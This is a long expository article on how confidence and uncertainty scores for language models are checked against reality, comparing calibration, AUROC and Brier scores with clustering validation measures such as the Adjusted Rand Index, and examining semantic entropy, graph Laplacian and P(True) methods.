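# External validation of uncertainty estimates in language models

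## What does it mean to check a confidence score against reality?

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It can generate a false statement as fluently as a true one, so researchers have developed many ways to assign an answer a number that indicates how far to trust it. A confidence score should express how likely the answer is to be right. An uncertainty score runs in the opposite direction and is high when the answer is doubtful. The field that develops these scores is called uncertainty estimation or uncertainty quantification.

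The main practical use of confidence scores is filtering. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, describe a typical arrangement in which an automated system acts on the answers whose score clears a threshold and passes the rest to a human reviewer. This filter is only as good as the score, so someone has to check the score too. The obvious way to check an answer is to look up the facts, but no reference work lists whether 80% was the right score to give it.

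### How a model produces answers and scores

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same question yields the same answer each time. Sampling picks tokens at random, favouring the probable ones, so the same question can yield different answers. In an example from *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B was asked who voiced Gomez in Hanna and Barbera's Addams Family cartoons. It gave the correct name, John Astin, under greedy decoding, but sometimes gave Ted Cassidy under sampling.

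*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods of 159 papers by where in this process they get the confidence score. Some methods average the token probabilities. Others ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask it whether its own answer is true and use the probability of the token "True" as the score. Sampling methods draw several answers, treat equivalent answers such as "10 cents" and "$0.10" as the same, and measure how much the answers agree. Other methods train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right.

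None of these quantities is defined as the probability that the answer is right. The probability of an answer's tokens measures how likely the model was to write those words, so a true answer can score low because its wording is unusual, and a popular misconception can score high. Researchers have to test whether any of these numbers works as a confidence score.

### One answer and a hundred answers

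A single answer usually can't confirm or refute a model's confidence score. Suppose a model answers a question with 80% confidence. If the answer is right, that outcome is consistent with a score of 80%, but also with 55% or 99%. If the answer is wrong, the score may still be accurate, because 80% confidence allows for one wrong answer in five. Höltgen (2026) notes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that scores close to 0 or 1 are an exception. For example, one wrong answer at 100% confidence refutes the score.

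A confidence score of 80% can be tested on a hundred answers that received it. If the score is accurate and the answers are independent, the number of right answers will vary around 80 with a standard deviation of 4 (the square root of 100 × 0.8 × 0.2). About 95% of such batches will contain between 72 and 88 right answers. A batch with only 60 is five standard deviations below the expected number, which is strong evidence that the score is wrong.

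In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) discusses a card game described by earlier authors. The player loses if the dealer turns up a diamond and wins otherwise, so the chance of a win is 75%. The share of wins should fall between 74% and 76% over 10,000 deals, between 72% and 78% over 1,000 deals, and between 66% and 82% over 100 deals. The earlier authors extended the calculation to a single deal and got a range of 12% to 99%. Dawid rejects that step because a single deal ends in either a win or a loss, which no range of percentages describes.

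*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves a limit on testing forecasters that always give the same forecast for the same case. When practically no case comes up twice, no test on a finite set of data can determine whether such a forecaster's probabilities are right for each case, unless the tolerance is so loose that passing means nothing. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove this limit.

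### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A batch of answers can show whether a confidence score is calibrated, meaning that the share of right answers at each level of confidence equals that level. Of the answers given 80% confidence, for example, about 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

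A confidence score can easily reach zero calibration error without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If a model gets 70% of its answers right, a score of 70% on every answer is perfectly calibrated. But that score is useless for deciding which answers to trust more, and a filter based on it must accept every answer or none.

Dawid makes the same observation about weather forecasts. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every evening is calibrated, and so is one who says 100% or 0% and is always right. Dawid's remedy is to test calibration on subsets as well. If wet and dry days strictly alternate, testing only the odd days exposes the 50% forecaster, because it rained on all of them or none. Similarly, a language model that gives every answer a confidence score of 70% might be right 90% of the time on geography and 50% on medicine. Testing the medical questions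 alone would reveal this, but someone has to think of testing them separately.

### Ranking: the AUROC

Researchers most often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to test whether a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The AUROC is 1 if every right answer scores above every wrong one, and 0.5 if the score carries no information. A constant confidence of 70% also gets 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

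Here are ten answers in order of confidence, from the most confident to the least:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The wrong answer at rank 2 has one right answer above it, so it contributes one pair in the correct order. The wrong answer at rank 8 has six right answers above it, and the one at rank 10 has all seven. In total, 14 of the 21 pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.667.

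The wrong answer at rank 2 accounts for most of the reduction in AUROC. Without it, the AUROC would be 13 out of 14, or 0.93. It is a confident error, a wrong answer that the model gives consistently or with high confidence, and so a filter lets it through. The AUROC counts it only as a number of misordered pairs. If the three wrong answers were at ranks 5, 7 and 8 instead, the AUROC would still be 0.667, but a user who acted on the top four answers would make no mistakes, rather than one.

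The AUROC also depends only on the order of the confidences. The ten confidences could run from 99% down to 90%, or from 40% down to 10%, and the AUROC would be the same. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones. Taparia and colleagues measured how much Gemma 3 27B's answers varied in meaning when they worded the same question five different ways. On trivia questions, this variation predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.761. On grade-school mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.334, which means the model's answers tended to vary less when it was wrong.

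### The Brier score and its parts

A third measure, from meteorology, takes in both calibration and separation. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that the verification of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because people could not agree on a scale of goodness. His score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

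Later work split the score into three terms. The algebra, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out in full, is short. Group the answers by confidence. Let group k hold a share wₖ of all answers, with confidence pₖ and a share qₖ of right answers, and let b be the share of right answers overall, the base rate. Within the group each right answer adds (1 − pₖ)² and each wrong one pₖ², so the group's average is

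qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ).

Averaged over all groups, the last piece equals b(1 − b) minus the spread of the qₖ around b. Hence

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − b)² + b(1 − b).

The sum with the plus sign is the reliability term, which despite its name measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The sum with the minus sign is the resolution, which is large when the share of right answers varies widely between confidence levels. Higher resolution improves the score. The base-rate term depends only on how often the model is right, so changing the confidence scores doesn't affect it.

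Four made-up scores for the same 100 answers, 70 of them right, show how the terms behave:

| Confidence attached to the answers | Reliability | Resolution | Base-rate term | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 99% and 80% on the same two halves | 0.049 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.219 | 0.74 |
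| 100% on every right answer, 0% on every wrong one | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 1.00 |

Raising the confidence scores from 90% and 50% to 99% and 80% does not change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays at 0.74, but the inflated scores get a worse Brier score than a constant 70%. For this reason, some researchers report a skill score, the proportion by which a method improves on the Brier score of always stating the base rate. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) calls that baseline the "lazy" approach. The original scores have a skill of 0.19, and the inflated scores have a skill slightly below zero.

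Real scores show the same split between calibration and resolution. Alves and Vermeersch tested several methods on 10,705 answers from a model with two billion parameters. When the model stated its own confidence, the expected calibration error was 0.07, as low as any method's. But the resolution was 0.012, the lowest of all, and the AUROC was close to chance. The stated confidence took only eight distinct values. A classifier trained on the model's internal numbers was much worse calibrated, with an error of 0.22, but it had a resolution of 0.064 and an AUROC of about 0.88. A threshold of 0.5 on the stated confidence accepted nearly every answer, and 82% of the accepted answers were right, barely above the 80% for all answers. The same threshold on the classifier's score accepted about three quarters of the right answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were right.

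Anyone who looked only at calibration would have picked the wrong method here. Alves and Vermeersch add that poor calibration is less serious than poor separation, because a developer can repair calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but no rescaling that preserves their order can create missing separation. It is less clear how far the classifier's advantage generalises. About 98% of the answers came from one dataset, which gives the model a passage containing the answer, and the classifier had trained on similar material. On the 164 answers from the other dataset, its AUROC was only 0.62.

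*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a partly different pattern. Stated confidence was badly overconfident, while the classifier on internal numbers was almost perfectly calibrated. But stated confidence again had lower resolution than the classifier. The paper also notes that the three terms add up exactly only if all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. With bins ten points wide, the stated scores left a discrepancy of 0.003 to 0.006, which is between a quarter and a half of the resolution that Alves and Vermeersch measured for self-stated confidence, so small differences between methods deserve some caution.

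### What is the score supposed to match?

All these measures compare scores with answers that someone or something has marked right or wrong. But people who ask whether a confidence score is accurate may instead mean whether it matches the true probability of some outcome, or the model's own state of belief. Whether a check exists depends on which they mean.

The literature mostly tests whether confidence scores match the correctness of answers. Liang and colleagues found that 146 of their 159 papers evaluate uncertainty scores against correctness, and that 81 of those report only ranking measures, which would not change if every confidence score were divided by ten. Checking a score against reality requires a reference, meaning information from outside both the model and the scoring method, such as a verified answer. With a reference, evaluators can use a batch of answers to show that a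 score is bad.

The true probability of an outcome is much harder to determine. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked half of all days at random before the start of time, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The record of wet and dry days looks the same in both worlds, however long it is, so outcomes alone cannot establish that 50% was the true probability of rain on a given Tuesday.

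Outcomes can show that a forecaster's probabilities were wrong, for example if they average 30% over a large group of days and it rained on half of them. Roth and colleagues also show that when two forecasters disagree substantially on many cases, there is always a large group of cases on which the outcomes will show at least one of them to be wrong. Dawid judges forecasts by outcomes without committing himself to the existence of true probabilities. Höltgen goes further and argues that a probability is never a property of the event, because it always depends on which facts the forecaster chose to take into account. On that view, the only thing a confidence score can match is the outcomes in suitable groups of cases. The most obvious candidate for an exception is a random process that someone has built to known odds, such as a die.

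A confidence score can match the model's own state of belief without matching reality. Taparia and colleagues report that Gemma 3 27B, asked for Walter Matthau's first film, consistently answered "The Gangster", while the answer key has "The Kentuckian". If the model had attached 95% confidence to its answer, the score would have fairly described its behaviour but been badly misleading about the film. Liang and colleagues use the word "faithfulness" for agreement between a model's expressed confidence and its own state of belief. Researchers test faithfulness without an answer key by comparing two signals from the same model, such as its stated confidence and how often its sampled answers agree.

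Some researchers hold that this is all an uncertainty score should do. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) discuss this argument as an objection to their own view in *Position*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning. According to the objection, if biased training data has led a model to a firm but false belief, a good uncertainty score should faithfully report high confidence, and the fault lies with the model. Chen and colleagues grant that this aim is coherent and useful for studying models, but reply that it does nothing for safety, where a score has to separate right answers from wrong ones. That seems correct for the filter that Alves and Vermeersch describe, because a reviewer who never sees the Matthau answer gains nothing from the score's faithfulness.

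### Internal and external validation

Statisticians who sort data into groups have long distinguished between internal and external validation of the result, and the same distinction applies to confidence scores. Internal validation judges a result only by properties of the data or outputs that produced it. Examples include checking that a model gives the same answer ten times in a row, or that its stated confidence goes up when its sampled answers agree. External validation compares the result with a reference, for example by looking up the model's answers in an encyclopedia.

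Chen and colleagues argue that the mainstream uncertainty methods for language models are a form of clustering, because they measure how well a model's outputs agree with one another and so miss errors that the model repeats consistently. They add that uncertainty estimation has no external check comparable to the Adjusted Rand Index, which scores a grouping by its agreement with a reference grouping, because nobody can observe how uncertain a model should be.

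This doesn't fit well with the measures above. Calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score all need answers marked right or wrong, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers compute AUROC against correctness labels. These labels appear to provide external validation, but whether they do depends on the correctness function, which is the rule, program, model or person that marks the answers. In many recent tests, it is another language model.

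## How do clustering researchers check a grouping, and what does the Adjusted Rand Index add?

Clustering means sorting items into groups without a list of correct groups. A shop might cluster customers by what they buy, and a biologist might cluster cells by which genes are active. An algorithm will always return some grouping, so researchers then have to check whether it is any good. They can use both internal measures and external ones such as the Adjusted Rand Index (ARI).

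### The silhouette coefficient

A common internal measure is the silhouette coefficient. For each item, let a be its average distance to the other items in its own group, and let b be its average distance to the items in the nearest other group. The item's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

An item's silhouette value is close to 1 when the item is much nearer to its own group than to any other, and negative when it is nearer to another group. The score of the whole grouping is the average of these values over all items.

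Suppose a language model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" six times, in 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13 words, and an algorithm measures the distance between two answers by their difference in word count. It puts the three short answers in one group and the three long ones in another. The two-word answer is on average 1 word away from the others in its group and 10 words away from those in the other group, so its silhouette is 0.9. The average over all six answers is very high, at 0.87. If the answers of 1, 3 and 12 words name Canberra and the others name Sydney, grouping the answers by city gives an average silhouette of −0.11.

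The silhouette measures only how tight and well separated the groups are under the chosen distance, and length is a poor measure of difference in meaning. A distance based on meaning would favour the grouping by city. But the Sydney answers would then form as tight a group as the Canberra answers, so the score would not indicate which city is the capital. Chen and colleagues compare uncertainty scores to the silhouette for this reason. In their view, a low uncertainty score, like a high silhouette, shows only that the items sit close together, not whether their group is correct.

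### Stability under resampling

Another internal check is to run the algorithm again on slightly different data. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes how researchers use this to choose the number of groups, k. For each candidate k, they make several altered copies of the data, for example by leaving out a random part or adding noise. They cluster each copy into k groups and compute the average difference between the results. Then they pick the k with the lowest average.

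For example, suppose the data form four round clumps at the corners of a square. With k = 2, the algorithm might separate left from right on one copy and top from bottom on the next. With k = 5, it has to split one of the clumps, and which one it splits can change from copy to copy. With k = 4, it finds the same four clumps every time.

Von Luxburg points out that the average difference grows with k even when the data contain no groups, so a fair comparison has to correct for this. Alterations that are too small make every k look stable, while alterations that are too large destroy the structure the researcher is looking for.

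A more basic problem is that the four-clump example depends on symmetry. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál study algorithms that look for the grouping with the lowest value of an objective function. The best known, k-means, places k centre points to minimise the average squared distance from each item to its nearest centre. They prove that if such an algorithm always finds the best grouping, then with enough data it is stable whenever there is a single best grouping, which can happen at any k. The four clumps are unstable at k = 2 because the two ways of cutting the square give exactly the same value, and real data are rarely that symmetrical.

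One of their examples has two clear groups, with points spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With k = 3, k-means has to split one of the intervals, so it puts its centres either at 1, 3 and 14 or at 2, 13 and 15. If both intervals hold the same number of points, the two solutions have the same mean squared distance from points to their nearest centres, and the result varies between samples. If the left interval holds 49% of the points and the right one 51%, that distance is 0.823 when the right interval is split and 0.843 when the left one is. Given a large enough sample, k-means will then split the right interval every time, so the wrong number of groups will look perfectly stable.

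K-means can be stable even when the data contain no groups. Ben-David and colleagues show that it is stable for every k on points spread evenly over a single interval, because cutting the interval into k equal pieces is always the one best solution. An algorithm that ignores the data and puts every point in one group is also stable.

In her later overview, von Luxburg attributes the negative result largely to the assumption that the algorithm always finds the best grouping. In practice, k-means programs start from random centres and can get stuck in a worse solution. Given two well-separated clumps and three centres, such a program splits one clump in about half of runs and the other in the rest, so the extra group makes the result unstable. When k is too small, the result can be stable or unstable, depending on small details of the data. The proofs for realistic k-means cover only a simple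 case with points on a line. Von Luxburg is "cautiously optimistic" about the method where the data contain a few well-separated, roughly round groups.

Instability is therefore a good reason to reject a grouping, but stability is a much weaker reason to accept one. A grouping may recur because the data have that structure, or because the algorithm has a fixed tendency, such as cutting an interval into equal pieces. Researchers can't determine which explanation is correct by running the algorithm more times.

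### Counting pairs

An external measure compares the algorithm's grouping with one from another source, such as people who have read and sorted the same items. The two groupings may have different names for their groups, or different numbers of groups, so their labels can't be compared directly. The Rand index, which dates from 1971, avoids this problem by comparing pairs of items. It is the share of pairs that are together in both groupings or apart in both.

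Suppose a model has given these six answers to the question "Where was Barack Obama born?":

1. Honolulu
2. In Honolulu
3. Honolulu, Hawaii
4. Hawaii
5. The state of Hawaii
6. Chicago

People who distinguish the city from the state sort them into {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}. A program puts "Honolulu, Hawaii" with the state instead, which gives {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. Six answers make 15 pairs:

| | Program: together | Program: apart | Total |
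|---|---|---|---|
| People: together | 2 (1–2 and 4–5) | 2 (1–3 and 2–3) | 4 |
| People: apart | 2 (3–4 and 3–5) | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 15 |

The two groupings agree on 2 + 9 = 11 of the 15 pairs, so the Rand index is 11/15, or 0.73. But nine of the eleven agreements are pairs that both groupings keep apart. With groups this small, a program that sorted the answers at random would also keep most pairs apart, so it would agree with the people on many of them.

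### Correcting for chance

The ARI removes the agreement expected by chance. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) traces the calculation to Hubert and Arabie in 1985. The calculation holds the people's grouping and the sizes of the program's groups (three, two and one) fixed, and assigns the six answers to the program's groups at random.

There are 60 ways to deal them. Any given pair, such as answers 1 and 2, lands in the group of three in 12 of those ways and in the group of two in 4 of them. The chance that the pair ends up together is therefore 16/60, or 4/15. This equals the share of all pairs that the program puts together, as it should, because random dealing doesn't favour any pair. The people put four pairs together, and each has a 4/15 chance of being together in the random grouping too. The expected number of pairs that are together in both is

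4 × 4/15 = 16/15, or about 1.07.

The program's actual grouping has 2 such pairs, and a perfect match would have 4. The ARI is the distance the program covered from chance to a perfect match, as a share of the whole distance:

ARI = (2 − 16/15) / (4 − 16/15) = 14/44 = 0.32.

For the general formula, let P be the number of pairs together in the reference, Q the number together in the grouping under test, T the number together in both, and N the number of all pairs. Then

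ARI = (T − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N).

Correcting the Rand index in the same way gives the same number. Random dealing produces an average Rand index of 0.61 in this example, so the program's 0.73 is only 0.12 above chance, out of a possible 0.39.

The Adjusted Rand Index is 1 when two groupings are identical and averages 0 when their agreement is due to chance. It can also be negative. *Understanding partition comparison indices* (2019) lists several methodologists who have proposed the index as a standard tool for validating clusters.

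A check that uses the ARI is external only if one of the two groupings comes from outside the data and the algorithm. Von Luxburg mentions the Rand index as one way to measure the difference between two runs in a stability test, and the ARI can serve the same purpose. In that case, a high value shows only that the algorithm produces similar groupings in both runs.

Even with an outside reference, the ARI has technical weaknesses. Large groups dominate the score because a group of 20 answers contains 190 pairs, while a group of three contains three. A program could break up every small group and its score would barely drop. The zero point also depends on the assumption that a random grouping would have the same group sizes as the real one. Many algorithms, including k-means, don't fix their group sizes, so randomly assigning answers to groups of fixed sizes may be a poor model of how their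 groupings would vary by chance.

### Mutual information

Other external measures quantify how much information one grouping gives about the other. Entropy measures, in bits, the uncertainty about which group a randomly chosen item belongs to. Mutual information is the number of bits by which that uncertainty falls when the item's group in the other grouping is known.

In the Obama example, each grouping has an entropy of 1.46 bits and the mutual information is exactly 1 bit. Normalised mutual information divides the second number by the first, which gives 0.69. But random dealing would produce 0.68 bits of mutual information on average, because groups this small often match by accident. Adjusted mutual information subtracts that amount, just as the ARI does:

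(1 − 0.68) / (1.46 − 0.68) = 0.41.

The correction again removes much of the apparent agreement. It is less clear whether 0.41 or the ARI of 0.32 describes the match better. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* calls the choice between the two measures an open problem and notes that many users report both.

### A test on language model answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used both measures on answers from a language model. They had trained models to add hedges such as "likely" or "somewhat doubtful" according to how well a model's sampled answers agreed, and wanted to check that the training had not changed the answers themselves. For each question, they pooled 20 answers from each of two conditions, such as before and after training, grouped the 40 answers by meaning, and compared how often each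 meaning came up in the two conditions.

Their program takes the answers one at a time. It picks a random member of each existing group and has a language model judge whether the new answer means the same thing. If it does, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one. The result can depend on the order of the answers. For example, "Honolulu, Hawaii" might join the Hawaii group because the program compared it with that group first.

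To test the program, Eikema and colleagues grouped the answers to ten questions by hand and compared the two groupings:

| Measure | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rand index | 0.960 | 0.039 |
| ARI | 0.476 | 0.196 |
| Mutual information | 0.924 | 0.068 |
| Adjusted mutual information | 0.568 | 0.170 |

They conclude that the agreement is high and the program is reliable. The uncorrected measures give that impression, but an ARI of 0.476 means the program got less than halfway from chance to a perfect match. The standard deviation of almost 0.2 also suggests that it did much worse on some questions.

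Eikema and colleagues don't explain why the Rand index and the ARI are so far apart. The most likely reason is that the answers fell into many small groups. Leisch, in *randIndex {flexclust}*, the manual page for a clustering program, notes that when there are very many groups, the vast majority of pairs are usually split between groups. The questions were also hard for the 13-billion-parameter model, which got only about 24% of them right. When a trained version was asked who directed "Two of Us", its five answers named four different people.

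A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose people and a program each group the same forty answers, which make 780 pairs. Each puts 32 pairs together, but only 16 pairs appear in both sets. Half of the program's matches are wrong, and it misses half of the real ones. The two groupings still agree on 748 of the 780 pairs, so the Rand index is 0.96, while the ARI is 0.48. Both are very close to the reported averages, but other combinations of errors could also produce them.

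This does not necessarily undermine Eikema and colleagues' use of the grouping. They also used the same program to compare two sets of answers from the same untrained model, so their baseline contains similar grouping errors. The errors matter more for an uncertainty score that depends directly on the groups, such as semantic entropy. If the program splits one meaning into two groups, the model will look less certain than it is.

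But even a perfect ARI would show only that the program groups answers the way people do, not that a score computed from the groups can predict errors. If a model names the same wrong director forty times, the people and the program will both put all forty answers in one group, so the two groupings will be identical. (The ARI formula gives 0/0 in this case, which software usually reports as 1.) Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not prevent a model from being confidently wrong.

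### Who decides on the right groups?

The ARI also depends on the choice of reference, and no reference is correct independently of what a person wants to know. The people in the Obama example distinguished Honolulu from Hawaii, and Eikema and colleagues instructed their model judge to do so too. Someone who only needs to know the state would sort the answers into {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6}. A program that did the same would have an ARI of 1 against this reference, but only 0.31 against the original one. Someone who only wants to know whether Obama was born in the United States would put all six answers in one group.

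Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that researchers should always evaluate a grouping in the context of its intended use. This is a problem for the common practice of testing clustering algorithms on data that already have class labels. Suppose an algorithm sorts animal photographs by whether they show water, grass or snow, while the labels give the species. Its ARI will be low, even though its groups are real and might be what a landscape photographer needs. A low ARI means that the grouping doesn't match the labels, but researchers need a separate argument that the labels describe the structure the user wants.

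Clustering researchers often have no labels, since someone who already had the right groups would seldom need an algorithm to find them. Von Luxburg says this is why choosing the number of groups is so difficult, and it is also why researchers turn to internal checks such as stability. They can use the ARI to test an algorithm on data that people have already sorted, but they then have to assume that it will do about as well on unsorted data. The AUROC is likewise available only for answers that someone has already marked, which weakens the contrast that Chen and colleagues draw between clustering and uncertainty estimation.

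## Are uncertainty methods for language models a form of clustering?

Chen and colleagues base their claim that mainstream methods are "just unsupervised clustering algorithms" on three methods, each representing a family. ("Unsupervised" means the method uses no information about which answers are right.) Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning, the graph Laplacian method measures how similar the answers are to one another, and P(True) prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true. The claim is true of semantic entropy and close to true of the graph method, but it doesn't fit P(True).

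### Semantic entropy

A language model spreads its probability over different wordings, but users care about what an answer means. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy of the three wordings is 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits). The first two answers mean the same thing, so grouping them leaves a 90/10 split between Paris and London. The entropy of that split, called the semantic entropy, is 0.33 nats.

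To compute it, a program samples several answers to the same question and sorts them by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues do the sorting with DeBERTa, a small language model that they use to judge whether one sentence implies another. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The program puts the question in front of both answers, because "Paris" on its own doesn't imply anything. It then works out each group's share p of the total and computes

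semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p.

Kuhn and colleagues calculate the shares from the model's token probabilities. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also uses a simpler version that counts the answers in each group. This version doesn't need access to the probabilities and performs about as well.

Suppose a model answers "Who wrote Frankenstein?" ten times, with six answers of "Mary Shelley", three of "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" and one of "Bram Stoker". If the program treats the two versions of the name as different people, the groups have six, three and one members, and the semantic entropy is

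−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90.

But both names refer to the same woman, so the right grouping is nine and one, which gives 0.33. The model's answers are the same under both groupings. If the model had said "Bram Stoker" all ten times, the semantic entropy would be 0, the lowest possible value, even though every answer is wrong.

Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping step against 300 examples they had labelled by hand. The classifier matched their labels in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and in 95.5% on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. These accuracies are not corrected for chance. Farquhar and colleagues describe an error at this step that made a model look uncertain. They asked it when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The program put these in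 separate groups because the full date implies the year but the year doesn't imply the full date.

The score still predicts errors fairly well. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per TriviaQA question from a 30-billion-parameter model. The answers had 1.89 distinct meanings on average for questions the model got right and 3.89 for those it got wrong. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the meanings reached 0.79.

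Semantic entropy is computed by clustering, and Kuhn and colleagues call their second step "Clustering". *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives the score from the standard theory of uncertainty in classification, as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that comes from a question having several possible answers. In this account, the model has a probability distribution over meanings, and grouping a sample of answers by meaning is a way to estimate the entropy of that distribution. This gives the score a theoretical basis, but it doesn't make the score a better guide to whether the model's answers are correct, because the distribution is still the model's own.

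The silhouette coefficient measures how good a grouping is, whereas semantic entropy takes the grouping as given and measures how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. If five answers are Canberra and five are Sydney, the grouping is very clean, and its silhouette is high under a distance based on meaning. The semantic entropy is also high, at 0.69, the maximum for two groups.

### The graph Laplacian

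Meanings don't always fall into distinct groups. A model asked which city had Zeus as its patron god might say "Olympia" or "Greece", which are related but not equivalent. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) therefore replaces the yes-or-no judgement of equivalence with a similarity score between 0 and 1.

For m sampled answers, they start with an m × m matrix W. The entry wᵢⱼ is the similarity of answers i and j, for example the probability, according to a classifier such as DeBERTa, that one implies the other, averaged over both directions. Each answer's similarities add up to its degree, and the matrix D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The normalised graph Laplacian is

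L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix. If λ₁, …, λₘ are the eigenvalues of L, the uncertainty score is

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ).

This is easiest to understand when every similarity is exactly 0 or 1, as in the Frankenstein example with groups of six, three and one. If the answers are ordered by group, W consists of three square blocks of ones with zeros everywhere else. Each answer in the group of six has degree 6, so the group's block in D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2) is a 6 × 6 square in which every entry is 1/6. This block has one eigenvalue of 1 and five of 0. Subtracting the matrix from the identity turns these into one eigenvalue of 0 and five of 1. Similarly, the group of three contributes one 0 and two 1s, and the single answer contributes one 0. Each 0 adds 1 to U and each 1 adds nothing, so U = 3.

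With exact equivalence, the score equals the number of groups. It doesn't depend on their sizes, so groups of 8, 1 and 1 get the same score as groups of 4, 3 and 3, although their semantic entropies are 0.64 and 1.09. With partial similarity, the score falls between whole numbers. For two answers with similarity s, it is 2/(1 + s), which is 2 for unrelated answers, 1.33 when s is 0.5 and 1 for equivalent answers. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, ten answers about which rock group Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters belonged to got a score slightly above 2. Ten more varied answers about the cause of the singer Kathleen Ferrier's death got almost 6.

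The eigenvalues come from spectral clustering, an established technique that uses them to estimate how many groups the data contain. Lin and colleagues call spectral clustering a "natural choice" for these data. Chen and colleagues describe the method as spectral clustering without the final step of assigning answers to groups, which is a fair description of the eigenvalue sum.

It fits another of Lin and colleagues' scores less well. This one is the average distance between pairs of answers, where distance means 1 minus similarity. It doesn't look for groups or estimate their number. Lin and colleagues compared the scores by rejecting more and more of the most uncertain questions and averaging the accuracy on those that remained. A language model marked the answers, and it was about 95% accurate when people checked its work. These are the results on TriviaQA for two generations of Meta's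 Llama models:

| Score used to reject questions | LLaMA | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 61.2 | 76.2 |
| Number of groups | 78.8 | 91.4 |
| Semantic entropy | 79.2 | 94.0 |
| Eigenvalue sum | 85.0 | 93.1 |
| Average pairwise distance | 85.3 | 93.1 |
| Perfect order | 87.0 | 96.5 |

The average distance did as well as the eigenvalue sum, and for LLaMA it did much better than the two scores that form explicit groups. Lin and colleagues also found that how they measured similarity mattered more than how they turned it into a score. So the useful signal seems to be how much the answers agree, and grouping is one of several ways to measure it. This supports Chen and colleagues' underlying point that the methods measure consistency, but "clustering" is a poor name for what they have in common.

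### P(True) and stated confidence

P(True) comes from a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues. Kuhn and colleagues describe a version in which a program samples several answers, lists them in a new prompt, asks the model whether a particular one is true, and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence score. Chen and colleagues describe a simpler version in which the prompt lists only the answer being judged.

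Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, is closely related to P(True). The model writes its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain". Early work trained models to do this, and later work often just prompts them. Chen and colleagues put P(True) and stated confidence in one family and use P(True) to represent it. Liang and colleagues separate them in their survey. They group P(True) with methods that read token probabilities and stated confidence with methods that use meanings, but note that stated confidence doesn't build an explicit set of meanings. Their "cluster" type includes semantic entropy but neither P(True) nor stated confidence.

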